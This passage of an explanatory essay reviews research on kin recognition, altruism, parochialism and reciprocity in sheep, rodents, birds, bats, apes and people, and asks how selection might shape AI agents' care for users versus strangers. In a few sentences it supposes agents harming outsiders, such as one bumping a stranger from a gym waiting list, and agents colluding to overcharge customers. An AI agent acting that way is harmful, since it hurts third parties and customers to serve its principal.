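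### How a ewe learns which lamb is hers

Lambs stand soon after birth and can wander off among the flock, so a ewe that nursed every lamb would lose milk to other ewes' young. According to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*, a ewe takes two to four hours to learn her lamb's smell and then rejects all other lambs. In a test about two hours after birth, reported in *Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation*, twelve experienced mothers averaged 3.4 aggressive acts toward an unfamiliar lamb and 0.08 toward their own. *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare* notes that smell works only within about 25 centimeters, but that by about 12 hours after birth a ewe can also identify her lamb from a distance by sight and sound.

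During birth, pressure on the cervix causes the brain to release oxytocin, a hormone that promotes maternal care. Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved*, describe how a ewe's response to smells changes around birth. The fluid that covers a newborn lamb repels her throughout pregnancy but attracts her around the time of birth, so she approaches the lamb and licks it. Birth also raises the level of noradrenaline in the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells. This reduces the inhibition of the cells that relay smell signals, so the connections for the lamb's odor can strengthen.

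When researchers recorded from these cells in pregnant ewes, none responded to the smell of lambs, though they did respond to food. After birth, many responded to lambs, and a few responded most strongly to the ewe's own lamb. Keller and Lévy suggest that an inhibitory chemical, GABA, then quiets the other cells so that her own lamb's smell stands out. The signal travels to two parts of the amygdala and then to the medial preoptic area, which drives mothering in both sheep and rats.

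When researchers numbed either of two parts of the amygdala in ewes during the first eight hours after they gave birth, the ewes stayed willing to nurse but didn't learn which lamb was theirs, and they let strange lambs suckle. Ewes that have lost their sense of smell also nurse any lamb, though in first-time mothers the loss reduces licking and calling as well. So a ewe's willingness to mother is partly separate from her choice of whom to mother. Hinton's proposal to give AIs a maternal instinct would have to specify both.

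Rats and mice are much less selective. Their pups are born blind and stay in the nest, where a mother rarely finds another female's pups. Most female rats that have never given birth start caring for pups after about a week with them, and many laboratory mice do so almost at once. For *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) placed newborn white rats in 16 litters of a black-and-white strain, and the mothers there nursed them.

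House mice are selective when they choose nestmates, rather than when they nurse. Pfennig and Sherman report that females share nests with females that smell like themselves, usually their sisters. A mother who then nurses another female's pup is probably feeding a niece or nephew.

### Squirrels, tits and vampire bats

A ground squirrel that sees a coyote can call to warn others, at some risk to itself. For *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls*, Sherman (1977) studied marked Belding's ground squirrels in a mountain meadow in California. In 3,082 hours over three summers, he and his assistants saw 102 encounters with predators such as weasels and coyotes. Predators stalked or chased 13% of the squirrels that called and 5% of those that stayed silent.

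Female squirrels settle near their mothers, while males move away, so females have more relatives nearby to warn. At least one squirrel called in 40 of 47 encounters when only females were present, compared with 4 of 22 when only males were. Breeding females with a living daughter or granddaughter, but no other close relatives, called on 18 of 27 occasions, compared with 5 of 24 for breeding females with no known living relatives. A living mother or sister had a similar effect (13 of 18 occasions, against 3 of 17), so the calls aren't only a form of parental care.

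The squirrels don't seem to check whether their relatives are in danger before calling. Females called on 9 of 21 occasions when a relative was present and on 6 of 11 when their relatives were alive but elsewhere, though Sherman warns that these data are sparse. If the pattern is real, having family in the area is enough to make a female call, and unrelated squirrels within earshot benefit too.

Long-tailed tits, small woodland birds, sometimes care for non-relatives by mistake. Predators destroy most of their nests, and about a quarter of the birds that fail to breed then help another pair feed its chicks. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* (Morinay, Woodward and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 years of research on a population near Sheffield, England. Of 181 helpers, 57% helped a pair that included a parent, sibling or offspring, 13% helped somewhat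 more distant relatives, and 30% helped unrelated pairs. Failed breeders still favored kin when researchers gave them a choice between equally distant nests, so proximity alone doesn't explain the preference.

Long-tailed tits recognize kin partly by their calls, which chicks learn from the adults that feed them. When helpers assisted unrelated birds, those birds sounded as much like the helpers as relatives did, which suggests that the helpers mistook them for kin. But calls can't be the only cue, because *Helping decisions and kin recognition in long-tailed tits* (Leedale, Lachlan and colleagues, 2020) found that helpers brought more food to closer relatives but not to birds that sounded more like them.

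Despite these mistakes, helping still passes on more of the helper's genes, on average, than not helping. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) estimates the terms in Hamilton's rule. Each helper allowed about 0.29 more male chicks to survive and join the breeding population. Multiplied by the average relatedness between helper and brood, 0.16, this was a gain of 0.047, and the improved survival of the chicks' father raised it to 0.048. Helping reduced the helper's own chance of surviving to the next year by about 23 percentage points, a loss of 0.029 in the same units. The gain was therefore about two-thirds larger than the loss, though the survival figure depends on an assumption about how healthy the helpers were initially. On these estimates, the gain would still match the loss if relatedness fell to about 0.1.

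Vampire bats can feed non-relatives without making a mistake, because a bat that receives blood may later return the favor. Wilkinson's *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* found that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the recipient's opportunity to reciprocate. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, studied a captive group in which relatives and non-relatives were equally familiar. Over two years, they withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, and recorded which others fed the hungry bat. Past help from the recipient predicted donations better than relatedness did. Unrelated bats made up 64% of the pairs that shared food, close to the 67% expected if kinship made no difference.

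Strangers can join such a network, but it takes time. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues introduced unfamiliar females to one another. The bats began by grooming, which takes little effort. Mutual grooming increased before a bat first donated food, and few pairs went on to share food.

### Separating familiarity from kinship

In nature, relatives usually grow up together, so it is hard to tell whether an animal is responding to kinship or to familiarity. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues separated kinship from familiarity by raising rats with a strain other than their own. Each day for 12 days, they put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a clear tube. The free rat had 40 minutes to open the tube's door from outside before an experimenter opened it partway. A rat counted as an opener if it freed the other on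 at least three days, including two in a row.

The free rats were all males of the white Sprague-Dawley strain. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawley or black-and-white Long-Evans rats.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the trapped rat | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Only white rats | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Only white rats | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
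| Living with the trapped rat | Black-and-white cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived with one black-and-white rat | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Raised from birth by the black-and-white strain | White strangers | 1 of 8 |
| Raised from birth by the black-and-white strain | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |

Most of the fostered rats freed strangers of the strain that had raised them. If they had an inborn preference for their own strain, they should have freed the white strangers. They apparently hadn't learned what their strain was like from their own smell or appearance, either. Honeybees can learn to recognize kin from their own smell, at least in the laboratory. Pfennig and Sherman describe bees that grew up alone and still favored full sisters, who smelled like them, over half sisters.

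The comparison between the two fostered groups includes only 16 rats. If the trapped rat's strain made no difference, a gap as large as 1 of 8 against 5 of 8 would still arise by chance about 12% of the time. The stronger evidence is that 10 of the 12 rats raised with their own strain freed white strangers, compared with only 1 of the 8 fostered rats tested with white strangers. The fostered rats were more anxious, and no group was raised by foster mothers of its own strain, so fostering itself may have had some effect. But it didn't stop the rats from helping altogether, since most of the fostered rats tested with black-and-white strangers did help.

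Strain is also only a rough proxy for kinship, because two rats of the same strain needn't be close relatives. The experiment is good evidence against an automatic preference for the rat's own genetic stock, but it doesn't show how rats treat siblings and cousins. Other studies have had mixed results. *In search of prosociality in rodents* reviews seven, four of which found that strain or familiarity mattered. In one of them, adolescent rats treated members of their own group and another group alike, and only adults showed a bias.

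Living with a single black-and-white rat for two weeks was enough to make most rats free trapped strangers of that strain. This is encouraging evidence that care can widen, since the rats extended help from one individual to strangers that resembled it. But opening a door takes little effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rats would have given up much for those strangers.

### Care that lands outside its target

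A male red-winged blackbird feeds every chick in his nest, although about one in four has another father. Pfennig and Sherman explain this with a model by the biologist Hudson Reeve, in which an animal should accept anyone who resembles a relative closely enough. The required resemblance depends on how often the animal meets relatives, and on whether it is worse to help a stranger or to reject a relative.

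Suppose a blackbird has three chicks of his own in the nest and one of another male's, and that a chick dies if he doesn't feed it. Each chick he raises reduces his expected number of future offspring by C, a number less than 1. If he feeds all four, his net gain is 3 − 4C offspring. Now suppose he could tell the chicks apart by voice but got one in ten wrong. He would then feed 2.7 of his own chicks and 0.1 of the other male's on average, for a net gain of 2.7 − 2.8C. He does better by feeding selectively only if C is more than 1/4. If two of the four chicks were another male's, he would do better whenever C was more than 1/10.

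Adopting unrelated young is a much more serious mistake, but animals seldom have the chance to make it. Razik, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*, note reports of adoption in 120 mammal species and suggest that adopting non-relatives may be a by-product of ordinary parental care. They describe two captive female bats from sites 340 kilometers apart that had become grooming partners. One gave birth and died 19 days later, and the other nursed the orphan and fed it blood. Twenty other females in the colony did much less for it or nothing. Caring for a vampire bat pup takes about nine months, so adopting one probably reduces the adopter's reproduction. But orphans are uncommon in the wild, so selection can rarely act against bats that adopt them.

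Care occasionally crosses species too. In French Polynesia in 2014, a wild bottlenose dolphin that already had a calf took in a second calf, which appeared to be a melon-headed whale, and observers later saw it nursing. Such cases are so rare that a dolphin would gain almost nothing from being better at excluding calves of other species.

Cuckoos have evolved to exploit other birds' care. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs or chicks. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed that the cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, which leads the foster parents to bring enough food for a much larger bird.

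The warblers lose their entire brood through this mistake, so avoiding it would be a large advantage. Many hosts have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, but Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that learning to reject strange chicks could do more harm than good. A first-time parent can learn what its eggs look like because most of the clutch is its own. But a cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest, so a first-time parent that learned from it would treat later cuckoos as its own young and reject its real chicks. Even so, superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests.

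### How long a broad cue can last

Animals can also become choosier immediately, without evolving, when helping becomes more dangerous. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, trapped a hungry bat in a lit cage on the floor, so others had to leave their dark roost to feed it. The bats donated less often and in smaller amounts, and favored relatives more. Hunger also changes how cannibalistic spadefoot toad tadpoles treat their siblings. Pfennig and Sherman report that these tadpoles nip others to taste them and usually release siblings, but are less likely to do so when hungry.

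Among AIs, too, selection would remove care for strangers faster the more that care reduced copying. Suppose a lineage that cares about strangers leaves 0.1% fewer copies per cycle than a rival that ignores them. Starting from equal numbers, it would take about 690 cycles to fall to half the rival's size. If a cycle lasts three months to a year, as Lo and Zhao assume, that is at least 170 years. With a 5% disadvantage, it would take about 14 cycles, or 3 to 14 years. Replying courteously to a stranger's email might put an agent at almost no disadvantage, while leaving a stranger's gym booking alone could lose it a customer.

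An AI agent can usually identify its user from the account that gives it instructions, which is a more precise cue than a blackbird has. It could therefore restrict its care to that person without often rejecting them by mistake. In the blackbird example, a male that never made mistakes would do better by being choosy if caring for outsiders harmed him at all. Animals often care for outsiders because they can't exclude them reliably, and AI agents may not have that limitation.

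Still, care for strangers might persist if an AI can't lose it without also treating its users worse. The habits that make a model patient with its user may also make it considerate to others. Selection then couldn't remove care for strangers until a variant appeared that lacked it but still treated users well. Evidence from sheep suggests that such a variant needn't be very different, since a ewe's selectivity depends on learning her lamb's smell, and she can still be willing to nurse without learning it.

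Agents that respond to a broad cue could lose more over time as imitators exploit it. If agents gave their users' money or time to anyone who seemed to be in need, people and other AIs could profit by faking need. Users would then have a reason to prefer agents that ignored such appeals, including genuine ones. Imitation would also make it harder for AIs to favor their own lineage. Pfennig and Sherman point out that a gene that produced only a recognition cue could spread by attracting help without giving any. Similarly, if AIs recognized their relatives by a pattern in their text, a rival could copy it.

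Help is more likely to last when it reaches everyone with no extra effort, as the ground squirrels' alarm calls do. An agent that reported a flaw in the gym's booking system to protect its own user's place would also protect every other member. Selection wouldn't favor leaving them out, because the agent would gain nothing by it.

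## Does generosity within a group depend on rivalry between groups?

Soldiers risk their lives for one another while trying to kill the soldiers on the other side. If generosity and hostility evolved together in humans, selection might also produce AI agents that make sacrifices for their own firm or coalition and are hostile to everyone else. But if generosity can evolve without conflict between groups, people could have agents that are generous to their own group without being hostile to outsiders.

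### How war could favor altruism

In the best-known model of this link, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 members per generation (*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, 2007). Foragers inherit two traits that make them either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant, so there are four types. Altruists give something up to benefit their whole group. Parochial foragers are hostile to other groups, while tolerant ones are willing to trade with them.

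| Type | Pays for the group | Trades with outsiders | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Within a group, altruism and parochialism are both disadvantages. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce a benefit of 0.02, but all 26 members share the benefit, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026, while parochial people gain nothing. Tolerant non-altruists therefore have the most children in any group.

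In Choi and Bowles's model, a group with many altruists is richer, but the extra wealth doesn't help it grow, because group size is fixed. Its members' children compete with one another for the same places, as in Peter Taylor's island model. A group can expand only by winning a war.

Each generation, every group meets another. If the shares of tolerant people in the two groups are t₁ and t₂, the meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − t₁t₂. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. In a war, 14% of the parochial altruists on each side die. The group with more parochial altruists either wins or fights to a draw, and a bigger advantage makes a win more likely. If it wins, a fraction of the losing group's survivors also die, equal to 2.5 times the difference in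 shares. Children of the winners then fill the empty places.

Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another are parochial altruists, and everyone else is a tolerant non-altruist. A meeting between the groups has a 79% chance of turning hostile (1 − 0.3 × 0.7), and a hostile meeting has a 40% chance of leading to war. If the stronger group wins, it wipes out the other, because 2.5 × 0.4 is 1. Deaths among the winners' fighters reduce the altruists' share of that group from 70% to about 67%, but the group's children now occupy both territories, so the altruists' share of the two groups combined rises from 50% to about 67%. A draw would reduce it to about 47%.

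Altruism and parochialism, meaning hostility to outsiders, each need the other to spread. If everyone is tolerant, no wars start, so groups of altruists never expand and altruism dies out. If nobody is altruistic, hostile people give up trade with outsiders and gain nothing in return, because no one will fight. When a group has both traits, its hostility leads to wars and its altruists' willingness to fight helps it win them.

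A parochial altruist would leave more children as almost any other type, even counting how much one more fighter improves the group's chances of winning. Parochial altruism spreads because the groups that parochial altruists defeat usually contain fewer of them. The benefits of victory then go mostly to people who carry the same traits, as Hamilton's rule requires.

Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists. In the peaceful state only 4% were, and most people were tolerant non-altruists. Changes between the two states were rare, but they could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate Bowles had estimated for early humans from archaeology and studies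 of foragers.

Tolerant altruists, who would help their own group and trade with others, were uncommon in both states. So in this model, peace removes both hostility and generosity. But Choi and Bowles left out the other ways generosity might benefit the giver, including help in return from the people they helped.

### Doubts about war and migration

Group competition can favor altruists only if groups differ in how many they have. Choi and Bowles assumed that a quarter of people move to another group each generation, a rate they took from observations of hunter-gatherers. When they raised the rate or made groups larger, the groups became more alike, and both wars and parochial altruists became rarer.

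Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue that even good figures on ancient war deaths wouldn't settle the question, because the effect of war also depends on who fought whom. A victorious group may settle its descendants next door and fight them in the next generation. Both sides then have many altruists, so altruism gains little whichever side wins. Choi and Bowles matched groups at random in their model, which makes such wars less likely than they would be among neighbors who stay in place. The timing of migration also matters, because people who move after their group has made them healthy and skilled, but before it competes, take those advantages to its rivals.

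A similar problem could arise with AI agents. If two competing firms run agents from the same model family, their agents hardly differ in inherited generosity, though the firms may differ in many other ways. If one firm then outcompetes the other, that does little to make generous agents more common.

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found genes like the ones in their model. They also note that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism, so their model can't predict how people behave today without an account of learning.

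### Repeated dealings and group competition together

Many biologists explain human generosity by reciprocity rather than competition between groups, because our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly. Efferson and colleagues tested both explanations, separately and together, in simulations of 40 groups of 24 people.

The simulated people play a game in pairs. Both players start a round with the same amount of money. The first gives any part of it to the second, who receives double that amount. The second then gives back any part of their own starting money, which is also doubled. If both give all their starting money, both end with twice what they had. But in a single round, the second player does best by giving nothing back.

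When the same pair plays many rounds, each player follows a rule for answering the other's last gift. Two players who escalate, giving a little more than they received, end up giving everything, while two who de-escalate by giving less end up giving nothing. Efferson and colleagues also allowed an "ambiguous" rule, which most earlier models had ignored. Ambiguous players answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, so a pair of them settles on medium-sized gifts.

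Ambiguous players can undermine cooperation. Suppose everyone has $10 a round and gives all of it. Strict players would answer a gift of nothing with $2, and forgiving players would answer it with $7. Both kinds' responses rise steadily with the size of the gift, reaching $10 for a gift of $10. As long as everyone gives $10, the two kinds behave identically, so forgiving players can become common by chance. A new player who holds back $1 loses money against a strict partner, whose return gift falls by $0.80, or $1.60 after doubling. Against a forgiving partner, the return gift falls by only $0.30, or $0.60 after doubling, so the new player gains $0.40.

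In the simulations, ambiguous players spread this way until de-escalating players replaced them and cooperation collapsed. Repeated dealings alone never sustained cooperation once ambiguous rules were possible, even when pairs played 1,000 rounds.

Group competition alone did little better, producing cooperation within groups only when three conditions all held. Migration had to be at the lower of the two rates tested, with a third of each group moving per generation. People had to move before playing the game, so that a group kept its gains until it competed. And the outcome of competition had to depend heavily on which group was richer.

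With both mechanisms, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions, though not under all of them. Repeated dealings made cooperation possible, and competition between groups kept it from decaying, because groups whose members had begun to cooperate less tended to lose. The groups didn't have to differ much, since differences between them made up only about 4% to 7% of all the variation in strategies.

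These results suggest that generosity within a group depends on some kind of rivalry. But Efferson and colleagues define competition broadly, to include contests over a scarce resource and the spread of one group's culture at another's expense. A poultry breeder who replaces whole cages of hens also makes groups compete, although hens in different cages never attack each other. A developer could likewise keep the teams of agents that work best together without giving any team a reason to harm the rest.

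The simulated people evolved to give outsiders small first gifts and to answer outsiders' gifts with smaller ones. This is partly because, in the combined version, they played many rounds with a member of their own group but only one with an outsider. Efferson and colleagues note that dealings with outsiders contributed little to anyone's success, so selection on how people treated outsiders was weak. The simulations therefore don't show what would evolve among agents that trade with the same outsiders every day.

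### The experiments in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then had people play a single round of the game in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where state institutions have little influence on daily life. The players belonged to two farming groups, the Perepka and the Ngenika, who lived about 30 kilometers apart. The groups knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage.

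The 36 first players paired with someone from their own group gave more than the 37 paired with someone from the other group, and their odds of giving a larger amount were about 6.3 times as high. The second players decided in advance how much they would return for each possible gift. The 36 with a partner from their own group tended to return more than they would receive, while the 34 with a partner from the other group tended to return less. The simulations produced this pattern when they combined the two mechanisms, but did not regularly produce it with either one alone.

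The match is impressive, but ordinary experience could also have taught people whom to trust, since they deal with their neighbors constantly and with people 30 kilometers away much less often. The experiment also compares only one pair of groups. It does show that people can strongly favor their own group without any remembered conflict with the other.

Helen Bernhard, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran an earlier experiment in Papua New Guinea in which participants could pay to take money from someone who had treated another person ungenerously. According to Choi and Bowles, when the victim came from the participants' own language group, they punished offenders from another group more heavily than offenders from their own. Choi and Bowles see this as parochial altruism, since the punisher gives up money to defend a fellow member. The offender lost three times what the punisher paid, so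 punishing someone from the other group also left the punisher's group better off relative to it.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close relatives of humans, but they treat their neighbors very differently. Male chimpanzees silently patrol the borders of their territory and are more likely to attack when they outnumber their opponents. In *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) report that such violence kills 69 to 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year in nine communities. Over the 25 years that Choi and Bowles count as a generation, that is roughly 2% to 7% of the population. The 3.6% death rate in Choi and Bowles's warlike state falls within this range.

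A chimpanzee community can benefit from defeating its neighbors. At Ngogo in Uganda, one community killed members of a neighboring community over ten years and then took over part of its land. Elsewhere, females in larger territories have given birth at shorter intervals. But a male that stays home from a patrol avoids the danger and still benefits from any land gained, so it isn't obvious why any male goes.

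Male chimpanzees may patrol partly because patrolling benefits them. At Ngogo, males with more offspring in the community patrolled more often, which is one reason Lemoine and colleagues use the term "parochial cooperation" instead of "altruism". Males there were also more likely to join patrols with partners they groomed often. Chimpanzees thus have both conditions in Efferson and colleagues' combined model, lasting relationships within the group and competition with other groups.

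Bonobos often meet neighboring groups peacefully. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, studied two groups in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. As Science News reported in *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups*, the groups spent a fifth of the two-year study together. Bonobos from different groups accounted for 10% of more than 3,700 grooming interactions, 6% of food shares and 15% of alliances against a third bonobo. Only 14% of the bonobos that shared food with a member of the other group got food back during the study, though some may have received grooming or support instead.

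This generosity was selective. Bonobos that cooperated more within their own group were more likely to cooperate with outsiders, and they tended to choose outsiders that were also cooperative. The habit of helping group members seems to have extended to some neighbors, the opposite of what we would expect if helping within a group depended on hostility toward other groups.

However, bonobo groups do have conflicts. Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, counted joint attacks by members of the same group. Their figures work out to about 25 attacks per 1,000 hours of observation when neighbors were present and 7 when they weren't. When neighbors were present, about three-quarters of the attacks were on them. The paper also says that bonobos formed fewer coalitions around outsiders, but this refers to how likely each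 individual was to join an attack, not the number of attacks per hour.

Even so, these attacks looked little like chimpanzee warfare. On average, 2.4 bonobos took part, compared with 8 to 13 chimpanzees at two well-studied sites. When neighbors were present, male bonobos joined only 4% of the attacks they could have joined, compared with 23% when neighbors were absent. Bonobos also formed 63 alliances with members of the other group, mostly between females and mostly against males.

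In August 2024, a coalition of mostly female bonobos attacked Rose, a female from the neighboring group. Minutes later, a young bonobo from the attackers' group was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter, and the infant died the next day. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, describe this as the first documented death of its kind. They suspect that rough handling by an adolescent male contributed to it, and they doubt that the attackers meant to kill the infant. The same bonobo could evidently be hostile to an adult outsider and care for her baby. Chapman, one of the attackers, later held the infant to her chest, seemed to try to nurse her, and carried her body for two days.

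Several things may explain why the two species differ. In *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins about the evolution*, Samuni, Connor and colleagues (2026) note that bonobos and Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins both help unrelated outsiders, and that neither defends a range. Both also grow up slowly and have flexible social lives. Food may also matter. If bonobos have a more reliable supply, they can travel in larger parties, so neighbors will seldom find one of them badly outnumbered. Lemoine and colleagues caution that researchers haven't yet compared food supplies across sites well enough to test this idea.

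Evidence from bonobos suggests that groups can stay generous without frequent lethal conflict. It is weaker evidence about how that generosity first evolved, because bonobos' ancestors may have had fiercer rivals. The findings on sharing also come from only two groups, and the psychologist Shinya Yamamoto told Science News that bonobos at Kokolopori may have learned over generations to be unusually sociable.

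### How much people favor their own group

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted schoolboys in Bristol into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only their group. The boys gave more to their own group, and some accepted a smaller total for it to widen its lead over the other. Many later "minimal-group" experiments have also found that people favor their own group even when the groups have no history. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, lists proposed explanations, including a wish to feel good about oneself and moral norms of loyalty.

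*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined many experiments in which people could give something up to benefit others. People were modestly more generous to their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If the amounts people give follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen gift to an insider would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism.

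Favoritism could come from liking insiders or from disliking outsiders. Researchers can separate the two by including partners whose group is unknown. People who dislike outsiders should treat them worse than these partners, while people who mainly like insiders should treat insiders better. Balliet and his co-authors found that liking for insiders explained the results, which is evidence against the idea that generosity within groups always comes with hostility toward outsiders. But in most such experiments, the worst people could do to outsiders was withhold money, so the experiments could easily miss a wish to harm them.

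Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, measured favoritism toward compatriots among 18,411 people. Each participant made 12 decisions about how much of a sum to give to a partner, who would receive double the amount given. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality. On average, people gave compatriots 0.22 standard deviations more, with differences ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. For most participants the money was imaginary, but paying real money to some people in Brazil, India and Poland made no detectable difference.

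Favoritism varied far more among people in the same nation (standard deviation 1.25) than among nations (0.13). The rule of law, religiosity and the historical burden of disease did not predict which nations had more of it. Nations differed more in how much people gave overall, whatever the partner's nationality, than in favoritism.

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) uses a survey of 64,000 people in 60 countries to study how far people's altruism depends on their relationship to the recipient. In a 2022 draft, Cappelen and colleagues report that participants divided hypothetical money, and that universalism, or concern that doesn't depend on closeness, varied greatly both within and between countries. The final version links universalism to trust in a wider range of people, and finds patterns consistent with an influence of economic incentives and democracy.

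The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. Romano and colleagues' participants gave up their own money, at least hypothetically, and the group was always the nation. Cappelen and colleagues' participants decided how to treat different kinds of relationships, and their answers mostly reflected what they thought was morally right. People around the world may share a mild preference for compatriots but disagree about how much more they owe to family and friends than to strangers.

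### Favoring those who are likely to repay

Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, proposed that people favor their group because they expect other members to help them in turn. On this view, favoritism is a form of indirect reciprocity and doesn't require rivalry with another group. Outsiders receive less because people don't expect much help from them.

Suppose a favor costs the giver $1 and a returned favor is worth $2. If members of one's own group return favors 80% of the time and outsiders 40%, helping a member brings back $1.60 on average and helping an outsider brings back $0.80. Someone with no feelings about either group would help only the member. If outsiders returned favors 60% of the time, helping them would bring back $1.20, and the reason to exclude them would disappear.

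If this account is right, people in minimal groups should stop favoring their own group when the other members can't affect what they receive. In Tajfel's experiments, each boy gave nothing to himself, but the other boys were deciding how much he would get. In 1993 Yamagishi and his colleagues David Karp, Nobuhito Jin and Hiromi Shinotsuka reported an experiment in which some participants received a fixed payment that the others could not change. These participants did not favor their group.

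The meta-analysis by Balliet and his co-authors largely supports this. Favoritism was 0.42 standard deviations when each person's outcome depended on the other's choice, and 0.19 when the recipient could do nothing in return. It was also stronger when both people knew they belonged to the same group. If only the giver knows, the partner has no reason to treat the giver as a fellow member. Still, the remaining 0.19 is hard to explain by repayment alone.

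Romano and colleagues also tested whether people favor compatriots to protect their reputation. In half of the decisions, participants knew that their choices would appear online under a pseudonym, and in the other half their choices stayed private. If reputation were the reason, favoritism should appear mainly in public. Participants gave more in public, but the increase was the same for compatriots and others, and they favored compatriots about as much in private. Participants did expect more from compatriots, and those expectations correlated with favoritism. But generous people may assume that others feel as they do, so the correlation doesn't prove that the expectations caused the giving.

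A defender of the repayment account can reply that people evolved where few acts stayed secret, and that they still behave as if someone might find out. That reply works only if repeated dealings favored generosity in the past, and in Efferson and colleagues' simulations, repeated dealings didn't favor it without group competition. Both accounts may therefore be partly right. Competition between groups could have helped a habit of reciprocity evolve, and people today could follow that habit even when groups aren't competing.

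### Agents that trade with outsiders

Suppose two manufacturers use AI agents to buy parts from each other, and both profit from the trade. If selection acts on the agents, each account predicts something different.

In Choi and Bowles's model, trade makes tolerance more valuable. When two groups are fully tolerant, each member already gains 0.026 per peaceful meeting, nearly three times what a member loses by being altruistic, after counting their share of the benefit. If trade became more profitable, hostile agents would lose more by avoiding it, and conflicts would become rarer. But there would also be fewer of the wars that let altruists spread. The manufacturers would end up with agents that deal peacefully with each other and sacrifice nothing for their own firm.

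Efferson and colleagues' model suggests that the number of times agents deal with the same outsider matters. Agents that meet an outsider only once would probably evolve to be stingy. Agents that trade with the same outsider every day might cooperate, but their cooperation could decay as it did within isolated groups. Competition between marketplaces might prevent this. If buyers and sellers left marketplaces where agents cheated, both manufacturers' agents would belong to a group that prospers through honest trade between firms.

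On the repayment account, the agents should favor whoever is most likely to repay them, inside or outside the firm. Group membership matters only as a clue to reliability. An agent that could read a supplier's full record of past deals would have little use for that clue, so its favoritism toward its own firm should shrink. If it still favored its own firm's agents over outsiders with equally good records, expected repayment wouldn't explain why. Researchers could test this on real agents and check whether favoritism grows when firms compete more fiercely.

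Human history only partly supports the idea that trade widens care. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026) reviews evidence that people were moving raw materials over long distances at least 300,000 years ago, which suggests exchange between groups. In Madagascar, Masikoro farmers get much of their protein from Vezo fishers, and the Vezo rely on the Masikoro for manioc and maize. Among traditional societies, communities that trade more food with each other tend to have less conflict. But some studies find that trading partners go to war more often than other groups, and when Turkana herders in East Africa negotiate shared access to grazing and water, the sharing is usually brief.

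Trade also leaves out people who have no dealings with the agent, such as the gym member whom Bird's agent removed from the waiting list. Cooperation between groups can even create new victims. Female bonobos from different groups join forces against males, and the two manufacturers' agents could cooperate by agreeing to charge their customers more.

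## What artificial agents do when they are put under selection

Researchers can rearrange which simulated agents live side by side for hundreds of generations, which nobody can do with bonobos. They decide what each agent inherits, whom it meets and what allows it to reproduce, and then see whether the agents come to help relatives, their own group or everyone. Some agents follow two fixed rules, while others run on a language model.

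### Agents that help their own tag

In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which agents can tell one another apart only by a visible tag, such as a color. The agents occupy a 50-by-50 grid, with at most one agent per square. Each has one of four tags and two inherited rules, which set whether it helps neighbors with the same tag and whether it helps neighbors with a different tag. This gives four strategies: helping everyone, helping nobody, helping only one's own tag and helping only other tags.

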